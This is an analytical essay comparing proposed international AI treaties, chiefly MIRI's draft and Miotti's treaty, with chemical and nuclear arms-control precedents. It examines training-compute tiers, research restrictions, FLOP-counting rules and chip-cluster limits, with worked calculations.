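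In MIRI's supervised tier, the developer may use only methods on a whitelist that the technical body maintains, and that body can order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. The chemical schedules instead list what is controlled, so they did not cover the Novichoks until states added them. Under the whitelist, a new training method would be off limits until the technical body approved it, which would also delay useful inventions.

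Miotti's treaty requires much less. Each state must regulate systems between the two thresholds, and the developers of those systems must show that they follow suitable safeguards. The treaty's examples include information security, risk assessments with explicit probabilities, predictions of dangerous capabilities, and outside audits. The treaty does not require approval from international inspectors. Two governments could write very different rules and both comply, which would give developers a reason to move to the more lenient country.

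The free tiers also differ. The 2023 treaty places no threshold duties on developers below 10²¹ FLOP, but it expressly preserves each state's right to regulate smaller systems or to use other criteria, such as test scores. MIRI's draft requires neither oversight nor approval for runs in its free tier, but it restricts certain research at every scale, so using a forbidden training method in a small experiment would still violate the draft.

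### Exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety tests

The MIRI draft lets the technical body grant exceptions, called carve-outs, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and any other activity that the body's Director-General considers safe. Each member of the Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, can veto a decision.

A carve-out can either permit a run above 10²⁴ FLOP under the technical body's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For example, a group of hospitals might want to use 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that finds tumours in scans. This run would be in the prohibited tier, but a carve-out could let the hospitals go ahead while inspectors monitor it. If they needed only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, inspectors would approve the run under a carve-out for medical imaging unless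 they found a reason to object.

These exceptions require judgments about what a model is for and what else it might do, which a compute threshold was supposed to avoid. A model that only marks tumours on images is plainly narrow. A language model trained on every medical journal and patient record might also count as medical technology, yet it could be a capable general system. The training article contains no test for telling these apart. The research article has one, based on whether the work advances "general cognitive capabilities", and drafters could apply it to the exceptions too. Even so, the decision would depend on the Director-General's judgment and the consent of two rival powers, each of which might suspect the other's medical projects.

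Miotti's treaty has no such exceptions, so a very large tumour-detection model would fall under its moratorium until the parties or the new agency changed the threshold.

### Controlled and prohibited research

Because better methods also raise capabilities, Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on training alone would let developers advance by the other route. They call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but consider them necessary here. Their draft restricts four kinds of work:

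- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper in compute;
- ways of training across scattered sites, outside monitored facilities, or of evading the thresholds;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A division of the technical body would place each restricted activity in one of two classes. Scientists may continue controlled research, but their government must monitor it and make it available to the division for review. States must ban prohibited research and may not fund, host, teach or publish it, or supply chips for it. These rules stop a company in one country from evading the ban by hiring a researcher in a second to operate machines in a third. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks, remains unrestricted, and the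 draft encourages it.

The draft does not say which of the four kinds of work belong in which class. It leaves that to the division, which would also answer questions from researchers who are unsure how their work is classed, and move the boundary as the field changes. Much therefore depends on decisions that no one can predict, such as how the division would class a statistician's method for training tumour detectors on fewer scans when the same method may also train chatbots on less text.

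Scher and colleagues cite the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent. It made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. The rule's legality is uncertain. In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but it later dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the rule violates the right to free speech. A similar rule for machine learning would affect far more people, because the knowledge is already spread across companies and universities.

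The research classes look more like the chemical schedules than the compute tiers do, because they also sort by kind, based on what a method is and what it could lead to. The schedules are usable because they list specific chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, that a chemist can look up. The draft has no such entries, so an AI researcher would have only four broad descriptions and the division's advice.

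### What the drafts take from the chemical and nuclear treaties

Scher and colleagues list precedents for each article of their draft, and they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention for several mechanisms. The convention's 97 declared weapons production facilities are a precedent for declaring and inspecting chip clusters, and its bans on transfers are a precedent for controls on chip exports. They also draw on its procedures for settling disputes, for withdrawal, and for making technical changes more easily than by formal amendment.

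The draft's precedents for numerical limits are the Washington Naval Treaty; the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; and the START treaty of 1991, which limited nuclear warheads and their delivery systems. The draft does not cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for the tiers. It comes closest to discussing the convention's schedules in its commentary on export controls, which quotes the convention on "prohibitions on production, acquisition, retention, transfer, and use", language that applies to Schedule 1 chemicals. The commentary uses the quotation to show that treaties can restrict ingredients and equipment, and draws no parallel with classes of training runs.

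MIRI's draft substantially changes some of the mechanisms it borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A state must answer another's request for clarification within five days instead of ten. The notice required for withdrawal rises from 90 days to twelve months, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters.

Challenge inspections change the most. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. The MIRI draft requires consensus from its own Executive Council. Since the United States and China sit on that council, each could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft compensates by giving both countries all the technical body's information and protecting their independent intelligence work, but its inspection right is still much weaker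 than the convention's.

More of the overall design comes from the nuclear treaties. The preamble and the basic bargain follow the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the bargain, members accept monitoring and keep access to a useful technology that they deny to outsiders. Scher and colleagues cite the cameras, seals and sensors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a precedent for continuously monitoring data centres. According to the commentary, the Executive Council is modelled on the IAEA's Board of Governors, though it shares its name with the OPCW's council.

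Miotti names the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as sources without saying which clauses come from which. The wording points mostly to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft's preamble speaks of catastrophe "visited upon all humankind", nearly the phrase that treaty uses of nuclear war, and both texts promise to share the benefits of the technology and to negotiate an end to an arms race. The ban is more like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because it forbids development, possession and use to everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five states that may have nuclear weapons.

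*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* is the only one of these works to discuss the schedules directly. It says they classify substances by their potential for misuse, and concludes from the convention that controlling ingredients can work when harmful and legitimate uses are hard to tell apart. The paper does not grade training runs in the same way, but under its proposal an international body would keep a tiered register of items needed to make advanced chips. The first tier holds the main manufacturing and design tools, such as ASML's lithography machines. The second holds components and consumables, including ultra-pure gases, and the third holds equipment for packaging finished chips.

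This register resembles a schedule in form and, unlike a FLOP threshold, identifies items by kind. But a schedule attaches different duties to each class, whereas the register applies the same declarations, transfer records and customs checks to all three tiers. The labels seem to mark stages of production more than degrees of danger. For limits on the number of chips, the paper draws instead on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's annual production quotas for controlled drugs and on OPEC's oil quotas.

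Aguirre, like other advocates, compares AI chips with enriched uranium, but considers the chips far easier to control because manufacturers can build in locks that restrict where they work, which other chips they may connect to, and how much they may compute. Scheduled chemicals such as thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, cannot be fitted with such locks.

### Bans that apply at any scale

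Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general-purpose criterion, any amount of a toxic chemical can count as a weapon, depending on what its owner intends to do with it. Two of the AI drafts have a comparable provision.

Miotti's treaty bans human-level AI, superintelligence and "other forms of highly dangerous" AI in a separate clause that mentions no amount of compute. A developer who reached human-level AI with 10²⁰ FLOP, a tenth of the lower threshold, would therefore violate the treaty, whereas a ban based only on compute would miss this case. Unlike the chemical rule, which depends on what the owner intends, this clause depends on what the system can do, so a developer with an innocent purpose could still break the treaty, even by accident.

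The treaty describes human-level AI as matching human performance "at a wide variety of intellectual tasks" but gives no test for deciding whether a system meets that description. Some governments might say that chatbots already do, and others would disagree.

Article I of the MIRI draft is closer to the chemical rule. States may not develop superintelligence "by any means" or seek to develop it. Because the ban covers seeking, a small project with that goal is illegal even if every training run stays in the free tier. The draft defines superintelligence more narrowly than the 2023 treaty does, as any AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Few people would claim a right to build such a system, but inspectors could hardly confirm that one met the definition before it was too late.

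To get around this problem, Scher and colleagues require the parties to presume that any developer who violates the training limits without the technical body's authorisation was aiming for superintelligence. Unlike the general-purpose criterion, which extends the chemical weapons ban to small amounts and unlisted substances, MIRI's presumption adds no restrictions below the limits. It only settles the motive of developers who have already broken them.

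Its closest equivalent in chemical weapons control is the principle of consistency, which lets inspectors treat an implausibly large quantity of a chemical as evidence of a forbidden purpose. Size is weaker evidence of purpose for training runs. Suppose the hospital group trains its 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP tumour model without applying for a carve-out. The draft would legally treat the group as trying to build superintelligence. It sets out no way for the hospitals to prove otherwise, so their only safe course is to apply before training.

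The presumption matters because Article XII allows any party to take "Protective Actions" against efforts aimed at superintelligence, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and outside emergencies states must first try measures such as sanctions. A strike on a hospital's data centre should fail those tests, but the presumption would give the attacking state one less thing to prove, and the Executive Council would review its decision only afterwards.

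## How training operations are counted

Neither the MIRI draft nor Miotti's treaty fully specifies which operations count towards its training limits. The most detailed public rules for counting them are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which cover the European Union's AI Act. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and they settle several points that the treaty drafters left open.

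### Two estimates of the same run

Developers can estimate training compute from the design of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction (the forward pass). Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about twice as many operations. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

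C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute C is about 6PD, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For example, training a translation model with 14 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (1.4 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just inside MIRI's supervised tier. Tokens count each time the model is trained on them. One of the European Commission's example models had 61 billion tokens of training data but was trained on them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion.

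The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds and H the peak speed of each chip. U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reach. If the company used 512 H100s for 48 days at 40 per cent utilisation, the estimate is 512 × 4,147,200 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4, which again comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

The two results match because the example assumes the right utilisation, which is the figure an outsider is least likely to know. An inspector could count the chips and the days but might have to guess the utilisation. A guess of 30 per cent would give 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and a guess of 50 per cent would give 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over MIRI's limit.

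A wrong guess about chip speed can cause a much larger error than that. The developer of a language model with 1 billion parameters reported using 370,000 hours of H100 time. The European Commission assumed the chips ran at 50 per cent of their peak speed and calculated 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the first formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens of training text to use that much compute, but the most used in any of the other examples is 36 trillion. Either the chips ran far below half speed, or they spent much of their time on work that the first formula leaves out.

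The EU guidelines let companies use either method if they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. That margin is tolerable when exceeding the threshold only means notifying a regulator. Under a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same margin would let a company honestly report 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for a run that used 1.09 × 10²⁴. Treaty drafters could require the top of the estimated range to stay below the limit, but a developer with a 30 per cent margin could then plan for no more than about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

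### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits. Using fewer bits makes arithmetic faster but less exact, and an H100 performs 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A treaty therefore has to specify whether an 8-bit operation counts as a whole operation or part of one.

Scher and colleagues would count training operations in two ways and use the higher total. The first counts operations in whatever number format the developer used, and the second converts them into 16-bit equivalents. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations and gives no rule for converting other formats. The European Commission counts every operation as one, whatever its format.

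The table applies these rules to the translation model's 8.4 × 10²³ operations. It assumes that operations convert in proportion to their number of bits, so one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones. MIRI's unit for chip performance works this way, although the draft does not say how to convert training operations.

| Format used in training | MIRI draft | Miotti's treaty, with conversion | European Commission |
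|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 16-bit | 8.4 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| 8-bit | 8.4 × 10²³ | 2.1 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |

A run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 16-bit arithmetic would therefore be illegal under the MIRI draft but count as only 7.5 × 10²³ under Miotti's treaty, which would leave it in the supervised tier. If 16-bit operations are not converted to 32-bit ones, Miotti's definition would give a run done entirely in 16-bit arithmetic a count of zero, because it contains no 32-bit operations. Miotti is very unlikely to have intended this, but a government defending one of its companies could argue for it.

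The main advantage of MIRI's rule over conversion alone is that developers can't lower their count by switching to a less precise format. The higher count for 32-bit operations probably matters less, since few developers of large models would choose the slower arithmetic. The Commission's rule is simpler because nobody has to record which parts of a run used which format.

### Sparse models

The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D is for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models are sparse, meaning that they contain groups of parameters called experts and each token passes through only a few of them. A sparse model might have 140 billion parameters but use only 14 billion, its active parameters, for any one token. Training it on 10 trillion tokens would count as 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP if P means the active parameters and 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if P means all of them. The first figure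 is in MIRI's supervised tier, and the second is more than eight times the threshold for the ban.

The European Commission has no special rule for sparse models. Its general formula, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, supports the lower figure because idle parameters add no operations. MIRI's definition also supports the lower figure, since it refers to the number of operations done. Inspectors would still need to see the model's design or its hardware records. If they had only the size of the finished file, they would overestimate this model's training compute tenfold.

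### Work around the main run

Besides the final training run, developers do a great deal of computing to try out settings, make attempts that they later abandon, and generate training text with other models. The European Commission counts operations differently for its two thresholds. For the threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models, companies count only the operations that contribute directly to updating the parameters. For the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which models are presumed to pose systemic risk, they count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities.

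The table compares the wider of the Commission's two counts with MIRI's definition of a training run, which covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters. The last column adds each item separately to the translation model's 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

| Extra work | MIRI draft | European Commission, wider count | Total if it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculating results to save memory | Seems to count | Does not count | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
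| A failed first attempt of 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Unclear | Probably does not count | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Fifty trial runs of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP each | Counts, perhaps as a separate run | Probably does not count | 1.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing private training text with another model | Outside the definition | Counts | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |

Any one of these items would move the model from MIRI's supervised tier into the prohibited one (the third total is 1.04 × 10²⁴ before rounding).

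To save memory, chips routinely discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them raises the number of operations per parameter per token from six to eight. The extra operations do not improve the model, which is a good reason to leave them out of the count. But hardware measurements include them, so an inspector relying on those measurements would have to know how much recalculation took place and subtract it.

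It is harder to decide whether to count failed attempts. A discarded run is irrelevant if the aim is to measure what went into a finished model. A treaty body that wants to limit what a developer can do has more reason to count it, because an abandoned run looks like any other while it is running, and the developer may have kept the weights. The European Commission leaves out computing that helps only because people learn something from it, such as research into more efficient training. That probably excludes most failed attempts.

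The same exclusion probably covers hyperparameter searches, in which developers train many trial versions to choose settings such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. Scher and colleagues explicitly include large searches in their definition of a training run, but they do not say whether the whole search counts as one run or each trial counts separately. Fifty trials of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP each would need no approval if counted separately, but would need it if counted as one run of 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

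Synthetic data is text generated by another model. In the table's last row, a model with 70 billion parameters generates 4 trillion tokens, and the company trains on the best half. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so the full batch takes 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP. The European Commission counts all of this compute, including the discarded half, because the developer had to generate the whole batch to select from it. If the text is publicly accessible, the Commission counts none of it, because companies may be unable to tell the text apart from other public data. If a treaty copied that exception, the company could bring its run back under the limit by publishing the text. MIRI's definition excludes all synthetic data, but inspectors could still examine it because developers must submit their training data before a supervised run.

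### The separate limit on post-training

MIRI's limit of 10²³ FLOP on post-training covers all further training of models that predate the agreement, even if the developer continues pre-training on general text. The model gpt-oss-120B, for example, has already been trained with about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If that compute counted towards the main limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the model would already be at five times the limit, and even the smallest adjustment would be illegal. If it did not count and the main limit applied only to new training, a developer could add almost 10²⁴ FLOP and end up with a model trained with nearly six times the compute allowed for a new one. MIRI's proposal avoids both problems by ignoring past compute and setting a lower limit on later training.

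Sorting models by date also spares inspectors from arguing over which stages of training count as pre-training. Developers do not agree on where pre-training ends, so a company could give almost any stage the more convenient label. But the definition leaves unclear whether a model still in training when the agreement takes effect counts as new. Suppose the translation model has received 6 × 10²³ of its planned 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP by then. If it counts as an AI created before the agreement, the company may use only 10²³ of the remaining 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If it counts as a new model, the company may finish training it with the inspectors' approval.

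In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers that another program scores, which raises the question of whether generating them counts toward the same limit. Suppose the translation model was finished before the agreement, and the company wants to improve it with a trillion tokens of scored practice translations. Training on them takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which is legal with approval. Generating them takes another 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and if that counts too, the total is 1.12 × 10²³ FLOP and the run is banned. MIRI's definition includes reinforcement learning but does not specify whether generating the answers counts. The European Commission's wider count would normally include generating the answers, as private synthetic data, but not training a separate model to score them.

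### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the EU guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the original developer does to it afterwards belongs to the same model and adds to its total training compute. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

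If the second company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for models with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for other general-purpose models. A treaty would need a similar fallback because many developers do not publish their training compute.

For gpt-oss-120B, the EU threshold of a third of the original compute is about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 17 times MIRI's post-training limit. Crossing the EU threshold also has much milder consequences than crossing MIRI's limit, which would break an international agreement. Under the EU rules, the company must mainly document its changes and the data behind them, with added duties to assess risks if the original model was in the systemic-risk class.

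The Commission chose a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, and it wanted to treat models of all sizes equally. MIRI's fixed limit restricts large models more. With 10²³ FLOP, a developer can train a dense model of 14 billion parameters on about 1.2 trillion further tokens, but a dense model of 140 billion parameters on only 120 billion. This suits a treaty aimed at the most powerful systems. For original models trained with less than 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the EU threshold is lower than MIRI's.

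The Commission does not appear to have changed its counting rules in 2026. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from July, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the indicative threshold for general-purpose models. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. A technical standard is not close either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission gained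 the power to fine these models' providers in August 2026, so a mistaken count could now lead to a fine.

### Adding up divided work

Drafters worry about divided work because how well a tier limits training depends on how it defines a single run. A developer could split one large project into parts that each fall in a lower tier and then combine the results. Work can also be divided without any intent to evade the rules, since developers improve models in stages and companies build on each other's published weights.

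Neither the definitions nor the training article of the MIRI draft contains a rule for adding up successive post-training runs. Read literally, the limit applies to each run, so ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on one old model would all be legal and would total 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each of these runs and could refuse repeated runs on the same model, but runs below 10²² FLOP would not need their approval. The draft does forbid states to break up groups of chips, or rotate them between sites, to escape monitoring. A similar clause could cover training.

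Miotti applies the limits to AI systems and the compute required to develop them, rather than to training runs. All the training behind a system would therefore seem to count, regardless of how many stages it took or who carried them out. This is a better starting point for adding up training split into parts, but the treaty has no rules for doing so.

If a developer combines the weights of several models, or starts a new model from existing weights, the European Commission counts the compute used to produce all those weights. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10²³ FLOP each would therefore give a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, even though averaging the weights takes almost no computing. The one-third rule, under which a company that modifies a model becomes its provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, is weaker because it compares each modification with the original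 separately. Three companies could each add 30 per cent to the same model, one after another, and none of them would become its provider.

A stricter treaty could require a running total of all the training compute used to produce each set of weights, including training by previous owners. That would cover merged models and long chains of fine-tuning, but it depends on records that do not exist for many published models. The treaty would also need a rule for distillation, in which developers train a new model to imitate an existing one. The Commission leaves the existing model's training compute out of the new model's total. If a treaty included it, any model distilled from gpt-oss-120B would start at 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and be illegal under MIRI's limit, however small it was. Such a rule would also be hard to enforce, because text written by chatbots is now common on the internet and developers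 may train on it without knowing its source.

The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this difficulty by using annual quantities, so a plant cannot avoid a duty by making its chemicals in small batches. An AI treaty could likewise count all the training an organisation does in a year. But a university with 200 unrelated projects of 10²⁰ FLOP each would then reach 2 × 10²² FLOP and enter MIRI's supervised tier, although each project is only a hundredth of the size that needs approval. Drafters could soften the rule by presuming that an organisation's runs belong together only if they share weights or training data, and by letting the organisation show that even those runs are separate.

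## Tiers for chips and clusters

Several drafts combine caps on training operations with limits on hardware speed, so that using unsupervised chips to exceed a cap would take too long to be practical. Inspectors can then concentrate on the faster clusters. The MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* all give figures for speed, but these differ widely, and one applies to running models, not training them.

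### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The draft by Scher and colleagues has only two tiers for hardware, free and supervised. The supervised tier consists of covered chip clusters, defined as any set of AI chips whose combined speed or memory exceeds that of 16 H100s. Each state must register its covered clusters and keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor how the chips are used. The draft bans no cluster for its size, so a data centre with 100,000 chips is legal if inspectors can monitor it.

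Large data centres would keep their current locations and owners. Someone with 30 chips in an office might have to move them into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to monitor chips from a distance, but they think the necessary security features are still two to five years away. Until then, they see destroying the chips as the only alternative to gathering them in known places.

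The draft measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which takes account of the length of the numbers as well as how many operations the chip performs on them:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step consists of one multiplication and one addition, so the formula multiplies by 2. It ignores the higher "sparse" speeds that manufacturers advertise for data in which many values are zero. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit arithmetic it performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, which gives almost the same result, so an owner can't lower a chip's rating by choosing another format. Sixteen H100s, the limit for an unsupervised cluster, have a combined TPP of 253,184.

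The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes (GB), the total for 16 H100s with 80 GB each. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why MIRI added this limit after publishing the draft. A developer might spread one large training run over many small sites, each below the speed limit. The original definition already prohibited this, but an inspector who found one site could not easily prove that it belonged to a network. The memory limit reduces the number of chips each site can hold, so the developer would need more sites, more money and more technicians, any of whom might report the operation.

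The draft adds up speed and memory only across chips in the same networked cluster. Chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a task. Chips in the same building count even if no cable connects them, presumably because their owner could connect them later.

MIRI chose 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre but slower than the links between AI machines. The weights of the 14-billion-parameter translation model take up 28 GB in 16-bit format. Sending them from one machine to another takes about 9 seconds at 25 gigabits per second and nearly 4 minutes over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second. Machines that train a model together normally exchange updates of this kind repeatedly, so a slow link leaves the chips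 idle most of the time. The rule about working together covers developers who accept that delay. It is harder to apply than the speed threshold because inspectors need evidence of what the chips are doing, whereas they can read a link's capacity from the equipment.

Two standard servers with eight H100s each come to exactly 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 GB, so they are still in the free tier. Adding a third server in the same building makes them a covered cluster. The draft's other examples of covered clusters are a group of 32 Google TPUv6e chips, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, and every supercomputer.

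### How long an illegal run would take

Scher and colleagues calculate how quickly the largest unsupervised cluster could reach their training thresholds. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and 50 per cent utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic:

16 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

At that rate, the cluster takes about 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where the supervised tier begins, and about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins.

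So the hardware limit helps enforce the ban but does little to enforce the supervised tier. Anyone with 16 H100s would need only a little over a week to complete a run that requires approval, and could do so without applying. To make such a run take a year, drafters would have to lower the hardware limit to about 0.3 H100-equivalents, less than one high-end gaming card. Scher and colleagues accept this gap. They consider it feasible to reach the lower threshold on undeclared chips and "somewhat impractical" to reach the upper one.

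The separate limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP, is easier to exceed, because the same cluster would reach it in only 73 days. A small company could take a model published before the agreement and train it past the limit on hardware that it may legally keep in its office. Scher and colleagues do not discuss this case.

Two years is also short compared with a halt that might last decades, but the delay grows with the size of the violation. A run using as much compute as gpt-oss-120B's, 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would take ten years on 16 H100s, and a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 2,000. The hardware limit therefore does little to stop a patient developer from going slightly over the cap, but it is a very strong barrier to training a model far beyond those of 2025.

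The result also depends on the number format. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a cluster with the same TPP performs twice as many 4-bit operations as 8-bit ones. If developers could do the whole run in 4-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year. The MIRI draft would count each 4-bit operation as one full operation.

### Why MIRI chose 16

One reason Scher and colleagues give for the number 16 is that it fits the training thresholds. They also think the training people can do on 16 H100s in a realistic time probably poses minimal risk, provided the bans on research hold.

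Another reason for setting the limit at 16 is that it would affect few hobbyists. Very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips, and Scher and colleagues note that nobody would exceed the limit by accident by owning a few old games consoles. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find. They expect even 16 to be challenging to enforce, but say that the technical body might have to reduce it, for example to 8. That would double the times to 15 days and four years, and the most anyone could run unsupervised would be a single standard H100 server.

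MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest limiting individuals to about eight H100s on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, they concede that people would lose something, and put the price of nine H100s at $270,000 or more. They argue that nobody should spend long looking for the exact point at which a cluster becomes dangerous, because a limit set too high could kill everyone, while one set too low hampers a few interesting projects.

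That argument persuades only readers who already think a small cluster might lead to catastrophe. It also doesn't determine how low the limit should be, because it supports a limit of four chips, or one, just as well as eight. The practical reasons better explain why MIRI stopped at 16.

### Speed limits in the two licensing plans

*A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* state their limits in FLOP/s. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, *A Narrow Path* requires a licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and sets a ban at 10¹⁹. *Keep the Future Human* sets its lower limit at 10¹⁸ and its upper limit at 10²⁰.

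The table converts these limits into H100-equivalents at full 16-bit speed and shows how long a cluster at each limit would take to reach the training thresholds in the same draft. The times also hold under MIRI's assumptions, because an H100 performs about as many operations at half speed in 8-bit arithmetic as at full speed in 16-bit.

| Speed limit | H100-equivalents | Time to the supervised tier | Time to the training ban |
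|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, monitoring | 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, licence (10¹⁷ FLOP/s) | 101 | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| *A Narrow Path*, ban (10¹⁹ FLOP/s) | 10,100 | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, reporting and verification (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) | 1,010 | 116 days | 32 years |
| *Keep the Future Human*, ban (10²⁰ FLOP/s) | 101,000 | 28 hours | 116 days |

MIRI allows the smallest unsupervised cluster, but that cluster could reach MIRI's training ban much sooner than the larger clusters allowed by *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre could reach theirs. This is because MIRI's training ban starts at a threshold a thousand times lower than the other two, while its hardware limit is only about 6 times lower than that of *A Narrow Path* and 63 times lower than Aguirre's. A low training cap is hard to back up with a hardware limit because the chips needed to exceed it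 are almost ordinary equipment.

If the limits in *A Narrow Path* apply to training clusters, they work well with its training thresholds. An unlicensed cluster would need three years to reach even the supervised tier, and the largest licensed one would need another three to reach the ban, so the authority would have plenty of time to step in. Koopmanschap and Barten list both limits as processing speeds, without specifying whether they cover training, inference or both. If the limits cover all AI clusters, a cap of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s would close any data centre with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, including those used only to answer users' questions.

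Under the main provisions of Aguirre's essay, developers would have to report the compute of any model that uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The essay's *Appendixes* also apply the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s figure to hardware. Chips in a high-speed cluster of that size would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing, and the governor would also receive data on their use. This rule covers both training and inference because it depends on how fast the cluster can compute.

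The upper limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies only to inference. A company could own 500,000 H100s and train a model on them at five times that speed, as long as it had permission and stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP in total. It could reach that total in about 23 days. Even if the limit covered training, it would achieve very little, as the last row of the table shows. Aguirre relies on registration and the remote permissions to stop an oversized training run.

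Aguirre proposes limiting inference because he thinks a training cap alone might not prevent a runaway process leading to superintelligence. A system could also become dangerous by running extremely fast or by connecting many models. He defines the inference compute rate as the compute used to produce an output, divided by the time since the previous output. For a network that runs steadily, he approximates this rate as the computing speed of the whole cluster.

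Those two measures can give very different results for a chatbot. A model with 100 billion active parameters performs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a conversation at 50 tokens per second uses 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is ten million times below the limit if each conversation is measured separately, but a cluster serving ten million conversations at once would reach the limit. Aguirre's main text refers to a system of connected networks, which favours measuring by conversation, since one user's conversation does not affect another's. The limit would then restrict a large group of AI agents working on a shared problem, but not ordinary services.

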